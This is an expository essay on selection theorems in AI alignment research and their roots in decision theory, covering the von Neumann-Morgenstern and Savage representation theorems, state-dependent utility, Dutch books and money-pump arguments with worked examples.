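# Selection theorems and their precedents in decision theory, economics and cybernetics

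## What selection theorems claim and the terms they use

A selection theorem is a mathematical result about which kinds of agent a selection process favours across a broad class of environments. The process may be natural selection, market competition or the training of a machine-learning model. An agent here is anything that takes in observations and acts on them, from a bacterium to a trading firm. John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) named these results and proposed a research program to find better ones. Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend), published it on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites that carry much of the field's informal work. Most of the theorems Wentworth had in mind were decades older than the name and came from decision theory, economics, statistics and cybernetics,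 the mid-century science of control in machines and animals.

The proposal starts from the question of what kind of thing a goal is. Theorists usually write a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, but they disagree about what counts as an outcome. Some theorems use the results of bets, while AI researchers often use states of the world or whole histories of states. Wentworth thinks human goals concern things that people infer but never observe directly. How to represent beliefs is similarly unclear. Wentworth suggested asking which formats selection tends to produce, rather than choosing one by taste.

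According to *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 episode of the alignment research podcast AXRP, two cases had pushed Wentworth that way. One was the bacterium *E. coli*, which biologists talk about as if it gathered information and made decisions. It tracks the sugar concentration around it, keeps swimming while the concentration rises, and otherwise tumbles and sets off in a random direction. But biologists' models of it are plain dynamical systems with some feedback loops, and Wentworth knew of no way to derive a goal or a belief from them.

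Financial markets posed the opposite problem. Theory seemed to imply that a trader whom nobody can drain of money must act as if maximizing a single utility function, so Wentworth looked for the market's utility function. Economists had already shown that in general it does not exist. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 shares each of Apple and Google, and later 150 of each. They may then be willing to swap the shares one for one or two for one, depending on which trades they made in between, because those trades determine which traders ended up rich.

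### Policies, utilities and information

A policy is a rule that turns whatever an agent has observed so far into an action. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is, and most decision theorists now read it as a measure of preference: the higher number goes to the outcome the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability given that act:

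EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) · U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it means staying dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and carrying the umbrella is the better choice. If the utilities were instead 4 for carrying it, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry and free, the outcomes would be ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. The gaps between utilities therefore matter as well as their order, though multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, changes no decision.

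A Bayesian posterior is the probability distribution an agent should hold after an observation, given the distribution it held before (the prior). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one. *Information Theory* (Ghahramani, 2000) gives an example that also illustrates the next two terms. A dinner guest has lost the number of a friend's flat in a building with four floors and eight flats on each. The prior gives each of the 32 flats a probability of 1/32. After a neighbour mentions that the friend lives on the top floor, the posterior gives 1/8 to each of the eight flats there and zero to the other 24.

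Entropy, H = −Σ p · log₂ p, measures a distribution's uncertainty in bits. For n equally likely possibilities it equals log₂ n, so the guest begins with log₂ 32 = 5 bits of uncertainty and has log₂ 8 = 3 left after meeting the neighbour. Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about one quantity that comes from learning another. The flat and its floor share 5 − 3 = 2 bits of mutual information. Two independent quantities share zero bits, so the guest would have learned nothing about the flat if the neighbour had only mentioned the weather.

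### The type signature of an agent

Wentworth took the term "type signature" from programming, where it lists the kinds of input and output a function has. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, an introduction for newcomers, gives the example of "add 1" and "multiply by 2", which have the same type signature because both take a number and return a number. Wentworth breaks an agent's type signature into three questions. The question of representation is what the agent's main components are and what mathematical objects can stand for them. The question of interfaces is what goes into and comes out of each component. The question of embedding is how these abstract components relate to the physical system that carries out the behaviour, such as neurons, circuits or traders.

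*Selection Theorems* uses expected utility maximization as its worked example. The representation consists of a utility function and a probability distribution. At the interfaces, both functions take in the outcomes of bets, which the environment specifies in advance. Observations update the distribution by Bayes' rule, and the outputs are the actions with the highest expected utility. The embedding is minimal, since the agent interacts with the world only through the bets, and its machinery only has to behave in accordance with the two functions. Neither function has to be identifiable inside the agent.

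A theorem of this type usually assumes part of the signature, sometimes a large part, and derives the rest. *Understanding Selection Theorems* lists the assumptions for a simple version of the expected utility result. There must be a resource, such as money, that anyone can measure and exchange, and the environment must favour agents that gather more of it. The agent must have a set of possible world states, and each of its actions must amount to a bet on them. The theorem then derives only the form of the decision-making part. Biological fitness fits the resource assumption awkwardly, because it is a label that observers apply to organisms, not a physical quantity that an organism could spend.

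The same introduction describes a cleaning robot that polishes a floor, then judges the room cleaner without polish, strips it off, and starts again. A second robot polishes the floor and moves on. The author explained the difference by saying that the first robot's goal takes the current state of the room as an input. Wentworth disagreed on a detail in a comment, drawing the kind of distinction the vocabulary is for. Both robots' goals may take in the state of the room, he argued, but only the second robot assigns each state a number and acts to raise that number.

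### The older results on Wentworth's list

Wentworth counted the following as selection theorems, or near relatives of them.

- Coherence theorems: an agent that does not act like an expected utility maximizer follows a strategy that some alternative beats. Wentworth put in this group the Dutch book arguments about sure losses, Leonard Savage's theorem, the complete class theorem of statistics and the fundamental theorem of asset pricing.
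- The Kelly criterion: among gamblers who bet repeatedly, those who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth have the fastest long-run growth.
- The good regulator theorem of 1970, which its authors published under the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it.
- The Gooder Regulator theorem, Wentworth's own repair of that result.
- The subagents argument, also Wentworth's: once an agent has internal state, as a market does, the undominated form is a committee with several utility functions.
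- The equivalence of maximizing utility and shortening a description of the world, which Wentworth called a very weak selection theorem.

Few of these mention selection. Wentworth acknowledged that a selection theorem "need not directly talk about selection" and may state only a property of optimal strategies. The reader must supply the missing step, which is roughly that if strategy A does worse than strategy B, a process that rewards performance will, other things equal, replace A with B. This requires that B is available, that the process can find it, and that the theorem's measure of performance matches what the process actually rewards. The Kelly criterion is the exception on the list, since it concerns growth directly and gives no one a reason to *want* logarithmic wealth. Wentworth told AXRP that "selection theorems" was a bad name, but for marketing reasons.

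A review posted under the proposal argues for this level of generality by comparison with computer science. Any program that sorts n items by comparing pairs needs on the order of n log n comparisons in the worst case, whatever the hardware or programming language. A good selection theorem would likewise hold across designs and training methods. The reviewer is also concerned that "agent" may be the wrong category, because a language model that has only learned to predict text is also the product of a selection process but fits the usual picture of an agent badly.

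### Four kinds of claim

The results on the list establish more than one kind of claim, and much of the dispute over them comes from mistaking one kind for another.

The weakest claim, which representation theorems establish, is descriptive. It is that an observer can describe the agent's choices by a certain formula. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, defines "represents" as it is used in these theorems. A utility function represents an agent when, for any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers the first to the second if and only if the first has at least as high an expected utility. Philosophers disagree about whether the function also corresponds to anything in the agent's mind, such as strength of desire, or is only a convenient summary. The theorems hold on either reading. They provide only an as-if description, which fits the choices and leaves open how the agent makes them.

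Dominance claims compare strategies. If an agent doesn't choose as the formula requires, some available alternative does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. This may be a severe criticism of the agent, but it doesn't involve rivals or the passage of time. For example, a shopkeeper with a dominated pricing rule can stay in business for decades if the shop across the road is no better.

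A claim about elimination requires a process that removes such agents or shrinks their share of the population. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) gives a recent example in which the selection is quite literal. The population consists of copies of one AI agent, such as the deployed instances of a model family. In each generation, every copy faces the same randomly drawn situation and must choose between two conflicting objectives, for example by sending a document or withholding it. The framework comes from an evolutionary model by Brennan and Lo, in which selection favours whatever behaviour makes the population grow fastest in the long run. That behaviour need not be the rational choice for any single copy.

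Structural claims describe an agent's internal parts. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) discusses the conjecture that a system which robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a model of the world and a search process. Thomas Kwa had offered a $5,000 prize for this conjecture. A search process here is a part of the system that receives a problem, returns a plan, and has almost no other interaction with the rest. Wentworth does not accept proofs of "behavioral equivalence" as support for a structural claim, and names the standard coherence theorems and the good regulator theorem as results that fail for this reason.

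A thermostat that switches a heater on below 20°C and off otherwise fits the descriptive claim but not the structural one. If we assign a utility of 1 to the action it takes at each reading and 0 to the other action, it maximizes utility at every reading. Inside it, a strip of two metals bends as it cools and closes a switch. No component stores a utility or a probability, or compares actions.

The same trick works on any policy, because a utility function can give 1 to the action the policy picks after each history and 0 to the rest. By that standard, a rock maximizes utility too. Replying to a reader of *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Wentworth wanted a sense in which *E. coli* approximates an expected utility maximizer and a rock does not. A descriptive claim has content only if someone limits in advance what the utility may depend on. If utility must rise with the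 sugar the bacterium absorbs, for example, most ways of swimming fail to maximize it.

Lookup tables are the harder case, because even that restriction does not exclude them. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* observes that any policy that performs well could be matched by a table that lists the next action for each sequence of past observations. Since the table makes exactly the same choices, it satisfies the same axioms, avoids the same dominated strategies, and does equally well in any competition that depends only on behaviour. However, the table grows very quickly. With two possible observations per step, there are 2³⁰ sequences of thirty steps, over a billion, and each needs a row. Compression does not solve this, according to *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, because even a table in the most efficient code keeps growing with the number of entries, while a program that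 computes the answers can stay short. A structural theorem therefore needs a premise about memory, program length or computing time as well as one about performance. It also needs varied environments. In mazes without loops, the rule "keep to the left wall" always reaches the exit, and a program that short has little room for a model of anything.

Economy of this kind may still not produce the expected parts. In a comment on Wentworth's 2022 post, Alex Flint described a planner that repeatedly samples several candidate models of the world, scores each against the data, and adjusts its plan towards what would work better under each model, in proportion to that model's score. It should arrive at the same plan as a system that first works out its overall beliefs and then searches for a plan, but its memory never holds those beliefs. Flint conceded that this planner would generally need more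 computation, and thought the interesting result would be a proof that the most efficient version must separate modelling from planning.

Classical work on control shows that an optimal controller can operate by updating a probability distribution over what it does not see, but not that a good controller has to. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves that if an agent has low average regret (shortfall from the best possible performance) on suitable prediction tasks, its memory must distinguish situations that call for different predictions. This structural claim is weaker than Wentworth's because it concerns the information that memory carries and does not require a separate module for it.

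### What would count as an advance

How much the work since 2021 has added depends partly on what counts as a contribution. Some of it consists of new theorems, such as Nayebi's. Wentworth also gives the example of logical inductors, which are procedures for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Earlier work had built one in the form of a market, and Wentworth extended the result to show that every logical inductor behaves like a market. Other work corrects existing theorems. Wentworth describes the Gooder Regulator theorem as taking a theorem "with a giant gaping hole" and filling it. Some work aims at clearer exposition, and *Understanding Selection Theorems* was an entry in a contest for that. According to *Agent structure problem*, Scott Garrabrant asked in a short 2019 post whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. For some years, the question had no agreed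 mathematical statement.

Fields value different kinds of contribution. Referees in mathematics or economic theory want to know whether a result already follows from published work, and a better explanation of a known theorem tends to end up in a textbook or survey. Philosophers are more willing to count a new distinction or a well-posed question as a contribution in itself. Readers in different fields can therefore disagree about whether the same work is an advance. Nayebi's citations reflect this division between questions and theorems. Nayebi cites Wentworth's post for the paper's aim, which is to show what competence requires of an agent, and cites von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, Conant and Ashby, and the control theorists of the 1970s for earlier theorems.

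## The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage, 1944–1954

Savage's theorem, which Wentworth placed among the coherence theorems, extends a result that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had published a decade earlier. Both are representation theorems. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a representation theorem derives numbers such as utilities and probabilities from an agent's preferences, rather than using those numbers to work out what the agent should prefer.

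The expected utility formula dates from the eighteenth century, when Daniel Bernoulli proposed that a gambler should average the logarithm of wealth rather than wealth itself. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* describes the twentieth-century hypothesis as formally identical to Bernoulli's. The attempt to derive it from axioms about preference was new.

### A utility scale built from lotteries

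By the 1940s most economists thought of utility as only an ordering. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utility to heat in its early history. When people could judge only that one body felt warmer than another, any numbers that increased with warmth could serve as a temperature scale. Thermometers left only the zero point and the unit to choose, and thermodynamics later fixed the zero point.

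To narrow the choice of utility scale, an observer needs some way to compare the gaps between outcomes. The economist Vilfredo Pareto had seen this, but von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted that anyone could observe such a comparison directly, so they used probability. Suppose someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk is offered either a cup of coffee or a glass with an equal chance of holding tea or milk. If the person takes the coffee, the observer has some reason to place coffee nearer to tea than to milk on the scale, without having observed anything but choices.

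A lottery assigns a stated probability to each possible outcome. Modern textbooks give four axioms for preferences between lotteries:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Continuity: if L is better than M and M better than N, then some mixture of L and N is better than M and some other mixture of them is worse. However bad an outcome may be, a small enough chance of it makes little difference.
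- Independence: L is at least as good as M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N is at least as good as pM + (1 − p)N, for every lottery N and every probability p above zero. Mixing the same thing into both sides in the same proportion never changes the ranking.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if the expected value of some utility function u represents them. Any other function whose expected value represents the same preferences has the form a·u + b, with a positive (a positive affine transformation of u). The original list of axioms does not include independence under that name. Independence enters through the notation, because von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote their axioms for mixtures of utilities rather than outcomes, which makes equally good things interchangeable inside any mixture.

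The proof, which they added in an appendix to the second edition, is long, but the idea is simple when there are finitely many outcomes. The best outcome, A, gets utility 1, and the worst, C, gets utility 0. By independence, a mixture of A and C improves as the chance of A rises. For any outcome B in between, the mixture is worse than B when the chance of A is 0 and better than B when it is 1. By continuity, there is a point between where the mixture is neither better nor worse than B, and by completeness the agent is indifferent between them there. The chance of A at that point is the utility of B, u(B). Each outcome in a lottery can then be replaced with its equivalent mixture of A and C, and by independence the agent is indifferent to the replacements. The result is a lottery between A and C alone, in which the total chance of A equals the expected utility of the original lottery. Since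 a higher chance of A is better, the agent prefers lotteries with higher expected utility.

Let A be tea, B coffee and C milk, and suppose a drinker finds coffee exactly as good as a 60% chance of tea and a 40% chance of milk. With u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, this gives u(B) = 0.6, which is enough to rank every lottery over the three drinks. An even gamble between tea and milk has an expected utility of 0.5, so the drinker must prefer coffee to it. A lottery with equal chances of coffee and milk has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the drinker must prefer it to a 25% chance of tea with milk otherwise.

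The figure of 0.6 need not measure how much the drinker enjoys coffee. Someone who enjoys coffee far less than tea, but hates uncertainty, could give the same answer. Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered whether their axioms already assumed the averaging of utilities, and replied that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". A separate pleasure or displeasure in gambling cannot be stated within the axioms without contradiction. They suspected that the axiom that comes closest to excluding it is the one that treats a two-stage lottery as equal to a single lottery with the same overall chances.

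Von Neumann and Morgenstern were less comfortable with the completeness axiom. They wrote that it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither rank two options nor call them equally good. They thought a theory without the axiom was possible, with a list of numbers in place of a single utility, but they left it to others to develop.

### Savage's states, consequences and acts

The probabilities in this theorem are given in advance. Von Neumann and Morgenstern read them as long-run frequencies, which suits roulette but not the question of whether a particular egg is rotten. They noted in a footnote that preference and probability could be treated together. The statistician Leonard Savage did this in full in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954 (Savage 1972). *On rereading Savage* (2021) begins the story with his predecessors Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno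 de Finetti in Italy in the 1920s.

In Savage's model, a state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, a consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. Savage's example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is holding a sixth that may be rotten.

| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
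|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg lost | Five-egg omelette |

If the cook is also unsure whether one bad egg spoils an omelette, the number of states doubles to four. If one decision leads to another, the acts become plans, such as "break it into the bowl, and if that goes wrong, have toast", and the person chooses once among plans that cover every contingency. Savage noted that the "person" may also be a family, a corporation or a nation.

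There are seven postulates, all about preferences between acts:

- P1: the preferences are complete and transitive.
- P2: if two acts have the same consequences in some states, it makes no difference to their ranking what those shared consequences are.
- P3: learning that an event has occurred never changes the ranking of consequences, unless the person had treated the event as virtually impossible.
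- P4: which of two events the person would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.
- P5: the person is not indifferent between all consequences.
- P6: if one act is better than another, the states can be split into finitely many pieces so small that changing either act's consequence on any one piece leaves the ranking alone.
- P7: if an act is at least as good as every consequence another act could bring, it is at least as good as that act, and likewise in the other direction. Only acts with infinitely many possible consequences require this.

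P2 is the formal version of what Savage called the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman considering buying a property wonders whether the outcome of the next presidential election matters. He would buy whether the Republican or the Democrat won, so he decides to buy. Except perhaps for P1, Savage knew of no other principle of decision outside logic that people accept so readily.

People do not always follow P2. In a problem due to the economist Maurice Allais, there are 100 lottery tickets. One option pays $1 million on every ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $5 million on tickets 2 to 11, and $1 million on the remaining 89. Many people take the certain million. If those 89 tickets instead pay nothing under both options, the choice is between $1 million on tickets 1 to 11 and $5 million on tickets 2 to 11, and many of the same people switch to the larger prize. The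 switch violates P2, because the two options pay the same as each other on the 89 tickets both before and after the change. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, cite experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which subjects consistently showed versions of this pattern.

Savage would not have counted that as a refutation. He acknowledged that the postulates were a crude and shallow theory for predicting behaviour. He mainly used them to check his own decisions for consistency, much as one uses logic to check one's beliefs.

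### Probability from choices between bets

Savage defined "more probable" in terms of choice. In his example, a person chooses between a brown egg and a white egg and receives a dollar if the chosen egg turns out to be good. If they choose the brown egg, they regard "the brown egg is good" as the more probable event. The definition depends on Savage's postulate P4, without which a different prize could lead to a different answer.

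P1 to P5 ensure that the resulting order behaves as a probability order should. For instance, no event is less probable than an impossible one, and if an event D overlaps with neither B nor C, then "B or D" is more probable than "C or D" exactly when B is more probable than C. Turning this order into numerical probabilities requires a standard to compare events with. De Finetti had assumed that the states can be split into any number of equally probable parts. Savage thought that simply assuming this could be criticized as ad hoc, though he conceded that it would hold for a person convinced that some coin was fair. P6 is logically stronger than de Finetti's assumption, but Savage found it easier to accept.

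The coin shows how the measurement works. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, all equally probable to this person. Suppose the person would rather bet on the brown egg than on any set of 716 sequences, but would rather bet on 717 sequences than on the egg. Then the egg's probability of being good lies between 716/1,024 and 717/1,024, or roughly 0.70. More tosses give a finer scale. Once every event has a probability, an act with finitely many consequences amounts to a lottery, and the utilities follow by the same calibration as for tea and coffee. The result is a probability function P and a utility function U such that the person weakly prefers act f to act g exactly when

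Σ P(s) · U(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s) · U(g(s)),

where the sums run over the states. (With infinitely many states an integral takes the place of the sum.) Given that U attaches one number to each consequence, whatever the state, P is unique and U is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

### Acts that nobody could perform

The cook has three acts and six possible consequences, but Savage's proof requires preferences over far more acts. It uses constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state, because P3 relies on them to compare consequences. It also combines parts of different acts into new ones and constructs bets that give any consequence on any event. The simplest way to guarantee that all these acts are available is to count every function from states to consequences as an act. With two states and six consequences there are 6² = 36 functions, and the cook must rank them all.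 One of them makes a six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten. Another destroys five good eggs and leaves no omelette even if all six were good.

Savage's advice about consequences makes the difficulty worse. A person going on a picnic buys either a bathing suit or a tennis racket, and prefers the bathing suit unless the picnic turns out to be far from water. This preference seems to violate P3. Savage answered that the real consequences are such things as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while everybody else swims, rather than owning a bathing suit. That restores P3, but the constant act that yields a swim with friends must now yield it even when the picnic is nowhere near water.

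According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Richard Bradley obtained a similar result in 2007 without the assumption about constant acts, by adding structure to the set of prospects, and Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu showed in 2018 that two distinct constant acts are essentially enough.

### Utility that depends on the state

Savage's probability is unique only on the assumption that a consequence has the same utility in every state. Suppose someone is indifferent between a bet that pays $100 if they stay healthy next year and a bet that pays $100 if they fall ill. On one reading, this person gives each state a probability of 1/2 and values the money equally in both. On another, the probabilities are 2/3 for health and 1/3 for illness, and money matters less to a healthy person than to a sick one. Multiply every utility in the healthy state by 3/4 and every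 utility in the ill state by 3/2. Then

2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 and 1/3 × 3/2 = 1/2,

so every act has exactly the same expected utility on both readings, and no choice between acts can separate them. The same trick works for any other probabilities that give both states a chance above zero. P3 rules out a person who likes money when healthy and dislikes it when ill, because the ranking of consequences would then change with the state. It cannot detect a change of scale that leaves the ranking alone.

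New evidence doesn't distinguish the two readings either. If a medical test gives a result that is three times as likely in people who will stay healthy, Bayes' rule changes (1/2, 1/2) to (3/4, 1/4) and (2/3, 1/3) to (6/7, 1/7). Weighting the second pair by 3/4 and 3/2 gives a ratio of 3 to 1, the same as the first pair's, so both readings still imply the same choices.

The economist Edi Karni points out in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* that the uniqueness of Savage's probability depends on treating constant acts as acts of constant utility. The axioms do not imply this, and no behaviour can confirm or refute it. Karni concludes that even if a person has numerical beliefs and satisfies every axiom, the claim that Savage's probabilities are those beliefs is untestable. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler give axioms in Savage's framework that allow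 utility to vary with the event. The probabilities are then not unique, and Karni and Schmeidler give a separate, economic reason for choosing one set.

This matters for inferring beliefs from behaviour, because two agents can assign different probabilities to the same events and still always act identically, if their utilities differ in a way that exactly compensates. A selection process that rewards only actions therefore cannot favour one agent over the other.

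### Whether the numbers describe a mind

Even when utility does not depend on the state, an agent's choices fit more than one account of its beliefs. As an example, Meacham and Weisberg replace each probability p with 1/(1 − p) − 2. An impossible event then gets −1, a fair coin landing heads gets 0, an event with probability 0.9 gets 8, and a certainty gets infinity. These numbers break all the laws of probability, but they rank events in the same order as the probabilities do. An agent with these numbers as its beliefs, and a decision rule that first converted them back to probabilities, would make the same choices as an expected utility maximizer.

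The philosopher Lyle Zynda argued in 2000 that rival representations of this kind differ only in notation, and that the real features of a person's beliefs are those that all the representations share. These features are roughly the person's ranking of possibilities by likelihood. On this view, it is a fact that someone thinks rain more likely than snow, but not that they think it *much* more likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that this leaves out too much. For example, people deliberate for longer when two likelihoods are close, and one person can be more confident of something than another person is, but a ranking of a single person's beliefs captures neither fact.

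Meacham and Weisberg think the theorems reveal very little about minds. They point out that you can represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller, but it remains a cash machine. In another of their examples, Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy, Moriarty, but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants Irene Adler in danger and knows how to put her there, but he still chooses the acts that keep her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow. Meacham and Weisberg would say that anyone who calls this state of mind impossible is adding an assumption that is not part of the theorem.

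They then consider whether the assumption is a psychological claim or a definition. If it is a psychological claim about actual people, the evidence is against it, because they violate the axioms and other models fit their choices better. If it is about imaginary people who satisfy the axioms perfectly, there is no evidence at all. If it defines "belief" as whatever the theorem yields, then everyone who has beliefs automatically maximizes expected utility, and the advice to do so is empty. Saying only that people should act *as if* they maximized expected utility does not help the theorem justify the advice, because that claim just restates the demand that they obey the axioms.

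David Christensen had tried to supply the link with a norm instead. He held that if you are more confident of B than of A, you ought to prefer a prize that depends on B to the same prize depending on A. Meacham and Weisberg reply that the odd belief numbers above also satisfy this norm, because they preserve the ranking of events.

A more promising defence uses inference to the best explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that the theorem does not exclude other formulas, but holds that such an inference seems to favour the expected utility reading as the one that uncovers the agent's beliefs and desires. The argument has some force for an agent who satisfied the axioms, because the rival account needs strange beliefs and a decision rule that happens to cancel their effect exactly. It has much less force for people, who don't satisfy the axioms. The theorem isn't needed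 where there is direct evidence of how an agent decides, as when an investment fund calculates expected values on a spreadsheet.

In the draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Edward Elliott looks for a test of when two representations of the same preferences describe the same psychology. Two representations may do this even if they assign very different numbers to beliefs, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature. But Elliott argues that non-additive, rank-dependent and state-dependent versions of the theory are not all psychologically equivalent, although they can determine the same preferences. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) tries to derive rules for preference from beliefs that are already justified in some other way, rather than recover beliefs from preferences.

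Economists have mostly felt less need to settle this. Dekel and Lipman hold that representation theorems should serve the goals of positive (descriptive) economic theory, which are prediction and understanding. An as-if description is enough for prediction.

### No environment, competition or mechanism

Neither theorem shows that someone who breaks the axioms will lose money or be overtaken by rivals. Savage imagined a critic who says that the postulates offend his personal taste, and that he would rather follow his taste than somebody else's theory. Savage admitted that he could not really refute this critic. He could only report that whenever he caught himself preferring f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt uncomfortable and found it easy to reverse one of the three preferences.

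The theorems have no environment either. Savage's states have no true frequencies, and his axioms allow a person's probabilities to match the world arbitrarily badly. Someone who is nearly certain that every egg in the shop is rotten, and who shops accordingly, can satisfy all seven postulates. Savage accepted that two reasonable people with the same tastes and information might still act differently, though a process that selected people for being well fed would quickly distinguish between them.

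Selection also responds only to what agents actually do, whereas the theorems begin with a ranking of all acts, including the 33 that the cook could never perform. Even a careful experimenter struggles to observe a ranking. If a hot man is offered a swim, a shower or a beer and chooses the swim, his choice doesn't show whether he prefers the shower to the beer, and it is too late to find out once he has had the swim. W. Allen Wallis suggested to Savage that the man rank all three and then receive whichever he ranked higher of two drawn at random. Outside an experiment, two agents whose rankings differ only over options that never arise will do equally well, even if one obeys the axioms and the other does not.

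Savage deliberately ignored the time and effort that thinking takes. Taken literally, his theory has a person consider every possible plan for the rest of their life and choose one now. Savage called this ridiculous and added that nobody can plan even a picnic or play chess that way. In practice, people isolate a small problem and apply the theory to it, but he could give no general rule for isolating one. Because thinking uses an agent's time and energy, selection could favor a habit that takes little thought and occasionally violates the axioms over a longer calculation that always satisfies them.

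A selection argument based on the two theorems needs a separate argument that an agent does worse by violating the axioms. Later writers on AI have often cited the theorems as though they contained that argument. Ramsey and de Finetti had begun to supply part of it before either theorem existed, by asking how a bookmaker could exploit someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability.

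## Arguments from sure loss and dominance in economics and statistics, 1926–2007

Ramsey mentioned the bookmaker only in passing in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926. Suppose someone will pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and another $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker can sell them both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will win, so the buyer gets back $1 and loses $0.20 whatever the weather. Someone who would sell either ticket for $0.40 also loses $0.20, because the bookmaker can buy both for $0.80 and collect the $1. A set of bets that guarantees one side a loss is called a Dutch book.

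### The Dutch book theorem and its converse

The theorem covers every violation of the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that the argument assumes a person will take either side of a bet priced at their degree of belief. Suppose they give horse A a 0.3 chance of winning a race, horse B a 0.3 chance, and "A or B" only 0.5. The bookmaker sells them a $1 bet on A and a $1 bet on B for $0.60 in total, and buys a $1 bet on "A or B" from them for $0.50. The payouts cancel whichever horse wins, so the person loses $0.10.

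The risk of a sure loss from violating the laws of probability would be a poor reason to obey them if people who obeyed them were just as exposed. In 1955 John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse theorem, that if a person's prices obey the laws, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Each bet has an expected value of zero by the person's own probabilities, so any finite set of them does too, and a quantity with an expected value of zero cannot be negative in every possible case.

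The loss is only potential, however, because the person can decline to bet or may never meet a clever bookmaker. The bookmaker could also mistakenly buy both tickets instead of selling them, and someone who will trade either ticket at $0.60 would then make a sure $0.20. The philosopher Alan Hájek called this a "Czech book" and used it to show that the usual argument is incomplete. He repaired the argument by letting people accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. People with consistent prices can then make sure gains too, but only people with inconsistent prices are exposed to sure losses.

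Logical truths are a harder case. The laws of probability require that each has probability 1, so a student who gives even odds to a formula that happens to be a theorem is open to a Dutch book, although those odds may be the most reasonable response to what the student knows.

Ramsey and de Finetti both regarded the fault as a kind of inconsistency. The buyer of the two rain tickets values a guaranteed dollar at $1.20 when it is split between two tickets, which looks like a mistake even if nobody exploits it. Inconsistency alone is not enough for a selection argument, which requires a bookmaker who actually appears, chooses the profitable side, and takes enough money to matter.

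### Money pumps and foresight

Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (2014) traces the corresponding argument about preferences to Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes in 1955. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a version set in 1955, in which an academic is choosing between three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs only a little salary, but prefers C to A because C pays so much more.

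The dean can exploit this cycle by charging $1 per trade. The academic starts with A and pays $1 to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. The academic now has the original contract and $3 less, and the dean can start again.

This money pump only works on someone who doesn't look ahead. Suppose the academic knows there will be exactly three offers and reasons backwards from the last. At the third offer they would pay to swap B for A, so accepting the second would leave them with A and $3 less than they started with. They would rather keep C, so they would refuse the second offer. The first offer is therefore a choice between keeping A and paying $1 for C. They prefer C, so they pay the $1 and stop trading there, without being pumped.

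Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, accepts this way out but describes sequences of choices in which backward reasoning itself leads to the loss. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz later simplified the design in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. In the version that Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump, the dean first offers to leave in exchange for $1. If the academic refuses, the dean offers B for A, and if they refuse that too, C for A. The academic would take C at the last offer, so the second offer is a choice between B and C, and they would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between A with $1 less and B. If they prefer A to B by more than a dollar, they pay the dollar, although they could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

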